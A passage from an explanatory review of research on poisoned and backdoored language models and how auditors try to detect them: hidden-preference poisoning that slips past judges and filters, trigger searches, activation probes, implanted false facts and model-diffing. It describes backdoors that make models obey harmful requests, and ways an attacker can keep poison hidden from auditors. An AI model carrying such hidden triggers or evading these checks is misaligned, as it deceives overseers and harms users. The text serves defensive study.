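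The judge also failed to detect the hidden preference. Its basic version flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, more than it caught in any of the poisoned ones.

The examples that the informed judge did flag look like guesses. In the data favouring the UK, it flagged an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and another that spelled "optimisation" the British way. In the data favouring Catholicism, it flagged an answer that suggested "choir" as a rhyme for "fire" and "spire".

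Draganov and colleagues also ran a test on poison that hides a code in its answers. In one dataset, the name of a flower encoded the answer to a multiple-choice question. GPT-5, which had the key to the code, caught all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. But the clean examples were multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, so a search for flower names would have worked just as well.

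### Training on the filtered data

Draganov and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on the filtered data and asked each one 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". The table shows how often the models named the attacker's target, averaged over the four models and four targets.

| What happened to the poisoned data | Named the target |
|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 55.7% |
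| Basic word count | 51.6% |
| Informed word count | 52.8% |
| Basic judge | 53.3% |
| Informed judge | 47.7% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 35.9% |

Models trained on clean data named the target only 0.25% of the time.

Paraphrasing worked best. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, but it reduced the average by about a third compared with random removal. For one model trained on the data favouring Reagan, the rate fell from 78% to 24%. These answers left little to rewrite ("Possibly false", for example, became "Could be false"), so paraphrasing might do more to longer text.

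They also tried four filters on embeddings of the examples: activation clustering, spectral signatures, an isolation forest and SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time, depending on the filter and target.

These failures are less informative than they seem, because most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples, so the filters had no clean majority to compare the poison with. A filter that correctly identified 6% of the examples as poisoned would still leave a dataset made entirely of poison.

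Draganov and colleagues had partial success with another defence, a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean data and of all four poisons. A real defender would have far less information than this. The classifier identified the correct category 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The poisoned text must therefore contain some detectable signal that the judge missed.

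The paper's claim that the attack survives 11 defences needs some qualification. The 11 include randomly removing 10% of the data, which is a control rather than a defence, and the classifier that stopped one of the four attacks.

An attacker would also need to supply much of the training data, because the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Someone who slipped 100 examples into a dataset of 10,000 would probably achieve little, but a company that sold or gave away a whole fine-tuning dataset could do much more. The effect was also unpredictable, and when the researchers tried to make a 27-billion-parameter model favour each of 30 public figures, seven attempts had no positive effect.

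### What a hidden preference says about false facts

The hidden preference doesn't fit neatly into either main kind of poison. It has no trigger and clean data dilutes it, which makes it more like the tomato prank than the marmalade moon, but the poisoned answers contain nothing false. "A software intermediary" is a reasonable short explanation of an API, and Charlotte Brontë did write *Jane Eyre*. A perfect fact-checker would approve these answers, and the model trained on them would still come to favour the United Kingdom.

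Poisoned text that teaches a false fact has to state or imply it. Each of the 100 poisoned tomato answers is wrong by itself, so a judge with accurate information about tomatoes could in principle catch every one. In rationale poisoning, the judge can check the explanation as well as the answer, though the explanation could also make the answer more convincing.

The filters' failure on Phantom Transfer is therefore weak evidence about how they would do on false facts, which none of the datasets in the experiments tested. The result shows that some poison without a trigger can get past a judge given an exact description of what the attacker did. It also shows that checking examples one by one can fail when no single example is objectionable. The same could happen with knowledge-based poisoning if an attacker misled a model with selected true statements instead of false ones.

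A judge looking for false facts would have a different weakness, because it may not have learned the correct facts. Filters based on training loss share this weakness. Describing the attack to the judge would help only if the defender already knew which claim was false.

### Questioning the poisoned models

The hidden preference was easier to notice in the trained models than in the data. Draganov and colleagues asked the models questions such as what their favourite thing was and where their loyalty lay, and GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed wrong. It flagged the models poisoned to favour Reagan in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model.

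The auditor could tell from this that something was wrong, but usually not what it was. GPT-5 mentioned Reagan in 40% of the tests of one model, 30% of the tests of another, and none of the tests of the other two. The comparison is also imperfect because the unpoisoned model was always Gemma-3, while three of the four poisoned models were of other types.

A more elaborate audit with Petri, an automated tool, did no better. Petri has one language model question the suspect model and another grade the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.8 and the unpoisoned one scored 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention a model needed.

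Draganov and colleagues then made a version with a trigger, in which the model favoured Catholicism only when the request mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this attack, and direct questioning became much less reliable:

| Model | Flagged without a trigger | Flagged with a trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
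| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

The auditor's questions didn't mention Reagan, so they were unlikely to elicit the planted preference. Gemma-3 still looked suspicious in most tests, but GPT-5 didn't identify a backdoor in any of the models.

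## Testing the model after training

Draganov and colleagues' auditor mostly failed to notice the hidden preference when it had a trigger, because ordinary questions didn't activate the backdoor. Planted false knowledge needs no trigger, but a tester still has to ask about the right subject and know the correct answer.

### Dormant and always-active poison

A tester would have to type "under a marmalade moon" to trigger the boots backdoor. If that phrase takes six tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of the same length. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too many to test, and a million ordinary gardening questions would probably never include the phrase.

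The tomato poison needs no secret phrase, but it can still be hard to find. If a gardening assistant could be wrong about 50,000 separate facts and a tester checks 500 at random, the chance of checking the poisoned one is 1%.

A tester is more likely to find a planted falsehood if it spreads to related answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks that depended indirectly on those facts, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. All but the most absurd falsehoods usually affected the model's responses to these tasks. If a falsehood changed 20 of the 50,000 answers, the tester's chance of finding at least one of them would rise to about 18%.

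A tester who searches for a backdoor also needs to know what counts as a bad answer. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because every model contains countless harmless links between a phrase and a behaviour. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes the model answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find these too.

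### Inputs whose answers barely change

Once an attacker types the trigger, an operator can look for it without having to guess what it is. In 2019, Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced STRIP, which checks each input to an image classifier by altering it and seeing whether the output changes. Versions for text replace some of the words with words from other texts. A clean film review should become harder to classify as more of its words are replaced, but a review with a trigger may keep getting the attacker's label as long as the trigger remains.

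STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when the classifier is unsure. For N altered copies, with pₙ(y) as the probability of label y for copy n, the average entropy is:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵧ pₙ(y) log₂ pₙ(y)

If the classifier gives every copy of a clean review a 60% chance of being positive and 40% of being negative, the entropy H is 0.97. If it gives one label a 99% probability for every copy of a triggered review, H is 0.08. The operator flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

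RAP, a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues, needs only one altered copy of each text it checks. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts that word's embedding so that adding it to a clean text lowers the classifier's confidence in a chosen label by a set amount. Adding the word to a text that contains the trigger should lower the confidence less, because the trigger largely determines the classifier's decision. The defender needs access to the model, some clean examples and a guess at which label an attacker would want.

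Both methods suit classifiers better than chatbots, whose answers vary in wording anyway. They can fail if the alteration destroys the trigger, which is likely when the trigger is a sentence structure. They can only catch a triggered input when it arrives, so they can't establish before release that a model is free of poisoning.

Rewording a question to see whether the model's answer changes does little to detect false knowledge, because a consistent answer shows only that the model has learned a claim firmly, not that the claim is true. A model poisoned to recommend deep shade for tomatoes may do so however the user words the question, just as consistently as a clean model should recommend full sun.

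### Searching about 800 models for triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find triggers before a model is released. They produced about 800 backdoored models by fine-tuning six existing ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or trusted clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor.

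The models had four kinds of payload. Some obeyed harmful requests, some labelled them as safe, some wrote in a very negative tone, and some were negative only about Elon Musk. The triggers for the first three included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, and Gen Z slang. Most models were trained with a poison rate of 10%. The training data also included normal answers to prompts without the trigger, so that the models would behave normally without it.

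The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor of each kind. The figure in parentheses is how often the same model showed the payload without the trigger.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful requests safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
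| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negative about Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Several of these backdoors barely worked, so failing to find their triggers would mean little. The 12-billion-parameter model, however, obeyed 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, so an auditor could reject it without searching for one.

Benchmark scores only partly revealed the poisoning. The backdoored models' average score on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of models fine-tuned the same way without poison. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points, falling in models that obeyed harmful requests and rising in models with either kind of negative payload. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering, but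 they measured the change against a matching clean model, which their auditor doesn't have.

#### Trying one token at a time

The most successful search was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

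This tests ranking more than searching, because the trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers inserted it where it had appeared in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token only about 19% of the time. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary with about five times the work. But there are 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, so even a two-token trigger would be impractical to find without some way to narrow the list.

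Ranking first can also be meaningless. In the 4-billion-parameter classifier, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the typical random token made it obey 53% of harmful requests. Elsewhere, other tokens worked better than the planted trigger, which ranked 23rd in one case and 345th in another. The abstract's claim that the method finds the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is therefore somewhat overstated.

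Still, a model that misbehaves when somebody adds a random token is unsafe whether or not it has a backdoor. The search would give an auditor good reason to reject it, even without identifying the trigger.

#### Following the gradient

Gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. They build a short string piece by piece, using the model's gradients to estimate which changes would make the payload more likely. Hughes and colleagues searched for five-token endings that would make the model start to comply with a harmful request. In a second version, they also tried to weaken the model's internal signal associated with refusing.

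Both found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training without using a backdoor. This is unsurprising, because the search rewards any string that produces the payload, and many such strings may exist for a given model. The search also had to return five tokens, although one of the main triggers was a single token.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how strongly a model's refusal depends on its weights. They calculate a number, σ₁, for how much a small change in the input alters that dependence, and compare it with and without a candidate string c:

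ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

They theorise that a backdoor bypasses the part of the model that handles refusals, so ρ falls, whereas a jailbreak leaves more of that part in use. They kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80, which removed most of the jailbreaks but retained nearly all the planted triggers. In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

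The method needs more testing. The paper gives the cutoff for ρ as 0.70 but uses 0.80 in the results. A real auditor would have to choose a cutoff without seeing where the trigger falls. The method also still requires a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

An auditor may not need the exact phrase to set off a backdoor if the trigger is a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases such as "POTUS Joe". The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which they had not planted, also set it off up to 97% of the time.

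#### An attack with no trigger word

The Musk attack, which Hughes and colleagues call entity steering, worked on at least 55% of the answers that discussed Musk and had almost no effect on other answers. The poisoned prompts were ordinary questions about Musk, his companies or his industry, with no inserted word. The researchers consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection. They say that neither a search over tokens nor a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can find it.

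That seems too pessimistic about asking plain questions. Like false knowledge, the attack affects anyone who asks about its subject, so an auditor could look for it by asking ten questions about each of 10,000 famous people. This would take 100,000 answers, compared with about 3.6 million for the search over 24,000 tokens.

The auditor would then have to decide which negative answers were unfair, since an accurate answer about a convicted fraudster should be negative. Comparing several unrelated models' answers about the same person might help. The approach would miss an obscure target, such as a local politician or a small company.

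### Other ways to find or infer a trigger

An auditor can sometimes get candidate triggers from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so an auditor can get a model to reproduce some of them. Triggers also cause distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token affects the processing of others. Their scanner uses both clues to reconstruct the trigger. According to Hughes and colleagues, it assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase, so it doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

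*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. It first finds changes to the model's internal activity that produce the payload, then tries to work out what kind of text would cause those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. They propose that a backdoored model will learn a second backdoor more easily than a clean model. Their test gives the suspect model and a clean model examples of a new trigger and payload, then compares their losses at the start of training. It flags the suspect model if its loss is lower by more than a set amount. The paper criticises other defences for relying on clean reference models, but its own test also requires one. There is also no obvious reason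 why the tomato poison would make a model learn triggers more easily.

### Reading a model's activations

In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a model's activations could be used to detect when a backdoor was active. The "sleeper agents" were models in which Anthropic had planted backdoors. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it processed "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, with AUROC values above 0.99.

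This was an impressive result for monitoring a model in use, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so an auditor who never types the trigger gets no warning.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked whether the same kind of direction could switch a backdoor off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests, because somebody making those changes could also add a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names.

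Harabor and colleagues tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters using steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. A direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than random ones. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

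This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because detecting a backdoor and switching it off are different tasks. Activations along a direction may rise whenever a backdoor is active without causing the payload, in which case suppressing them would not stop it.

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the model. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the model's score on a general exam by about a quarter. The negative-tone backdoor weakened no faster than the model's general ability. When they deleted 90% of the model, its exam score fell to the level of guessing, but the negative-tone backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

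An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for changes instead of relying on one direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and they report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But when Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of the refusal direction in clean and backdoored models in their companion post, they found the differences too small to use for detection.

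An attacker who controls the training can also try to hide the changes. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty for moving a model's activations or outputs on clean prompts away from those of the original model. With this penalty, the negative-tone backdoor still worked about 68% of the time in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor for harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half of their general ability. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether the attack evaded a detector. Someone who only supplies poisoned text couldn't use this method, because it changes the training procedure.

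### Finding false facts inside a model

A probe can also look for a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Such a probe may miss false knowledge planted by poisoning, because a successful attack changes what the model treats as true.

Slocum and colleagues demonstrated this problem by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents that supported it and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

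For most kinds of implanted fact, a truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions usually classified the false version as true and the real version as false. It did better only on the most absurd claims.

Challenging the model didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, but this only slightly reduced its false answers. The model also stuck to most of the falsehoods after a debate with another language model. In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, longer thinking made little difference. In one reasoning trace, the model mentioned the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

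Training implanted the absurd facts less firmly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester might therefore catch some false beliefs by asking about the same fact in several ways.

#### A probe trained to catch implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues then set an easier detection task. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 subjects with nothing implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from flagging anything the model had learned from generated documents.

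This probe caught most of the false facts, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. The facts it missed were the most plausible, and probably also the easiest for an attacker to plant.

Even the successes may depend partly on how the researchers wrote the documents. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference. The method also relies mainly on a set of labelled false facts already implanted in the same model, which a real defender would not have.

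Detecting edited facts in a model poses a similar problem. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a classifier trained to distinguish edited from unedited facts using a model's outputs and internal activity, but concludes that such detection doesn't generalise well. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of editing language models, notes that these classifiers need training examples and a list of inputs to check. Both papers cover changing a model's weights directly or supplying false facts in the prompt, not data poisoning, but a tester looking for poisoned facts would have the same difficulty choosing what to check.

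#### Comparing the model before and after

A tester doesn't need to guess the subject if the fine-tuning has left a visible trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including 20 with implanted false facts. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

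δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h is the list of activations from a middle layer. δ carried information about the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted δ into words for a model trained on false baking advice, the results included "Culinary". When they added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke, the model wrote about baking cakes.

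An auditor, GPT-5, received this information and was compared with a version that could only chat with the models. Another model graded the auditor's description from 1 to 5. For false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying the right subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Auditor's evidence | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
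| Activation differences and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These percentages cover all 33 models, not just those with false facts. The auditor could usually identify the topic a model had learned about, but seldom the specific claims.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail by comparing the two models' output probabilities. Their method writes a text one token at a time, scoring each possible next token by:

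(1 + β) log p_after − β log p_before

With their usual setting of β = 1, a token's weight is proportional to p_after² / p_before. Suppose the text so far is "Tomatoes fruit best in". The original model gives "sun" a probability of 0.9 and "shade" 0.01, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The weight is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for "sun" and 0.09/0.01 = 9 for "shade". If the method chose only between these two words, it would write "shade" about 96% of the time, although the fine-tuned model still gives "sun" the higher probability.

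Testers can look for implanted facts without prompting the model on a particular topic, such as tomatoes. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts per model, starting each from nothing or from one of four short words, such as "The" or "In". They also left out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model was more likely to continue text than to answer as an assistant. A language model then summarised the 50 texts, and a grader compared the summary with the implanted facts.

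The new method averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of the 20 combinations of model and false fact that Minder and colleagues had used. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details, such as names or numbers. The activation method averaged 2.42 under the same grading. The new method took 17 seconds per model on average, compared with 48 minutes for the activation method.

The generated texts also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a character invented by the language model that wrote the training documents. She was a cake researcher, a drug regulator or an expert on Roman concrete, depending on the false fact. For four of the five facts, her name appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents. An attacker who generates poison carelessly may therefore leave a trace in the finished model that is unrelated to the false claim.

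These results are the most encouraging evidence that a tester can find false facts without knowing where to look. But the output doesn't show whether what the model has learned is true. A hospital might discover that its model had learned a great deal about fever, and a doctor would still need to check those claims, though that is much easier than checking all of the model's medical knowledge.

#### When the trace disappears

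The models in these tests had learned from very narrow data, with every document about the same false fact. Minder and colleagues think this is why the trace was so clear. If all the training text concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text even when it reads something unrelated. This bias would not lower the loss if most of the data were about other things.

Their own experiment supports this explanation. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten documents about the false fact noticeably weakened the trace. With equal numbers of each, no auditor averaged above 2, so the auditors could at best identify the subject. The added pages also weakened the false beliefs, especially in one Llama model, but in the other models the beliefs weakened much less than the trace. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mixture, and most of their implanted facts held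 up well under questioning.

A realistic attack would probably leave an even fainter trace. Xie and colleagues poisoned only 8.8% of the examples in their fever experiment, and the rest were correct medical questions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original might show only that somebody had trained it on medicine, which the hospital would already know.

The type of training text may also affect how easily an auditor can find a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 56 models with planted behaviours. The auditor did better on models trained on generated documents than on those trained on demonstrations. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poison written as documents survived later training much better than poison written as demonstrations. The more durable form might also be easier to audit, although the two studies planted different behaviours. The auditor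 in *AuditBench* did best with tools that only questioned the model, such as another model that wrote varied prompts, rather than tools that examined its internal workings.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't reveal poison that was already there. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, both versions contain the falsehood, and subtracting one from the other tends to cancel it out. The developer could instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining, but the poison may be spread thinly across the whole run.

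Monitoring the training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an auditor repeat individual training steps on the data the developer claims to have used, then check that the resulting weights match the developer's. This can expose a developer who secretly adds poisoned examples. But if an outsider has already poisoned the declared data, repeating the step will produce the same poisoned weights, and the check will pass.
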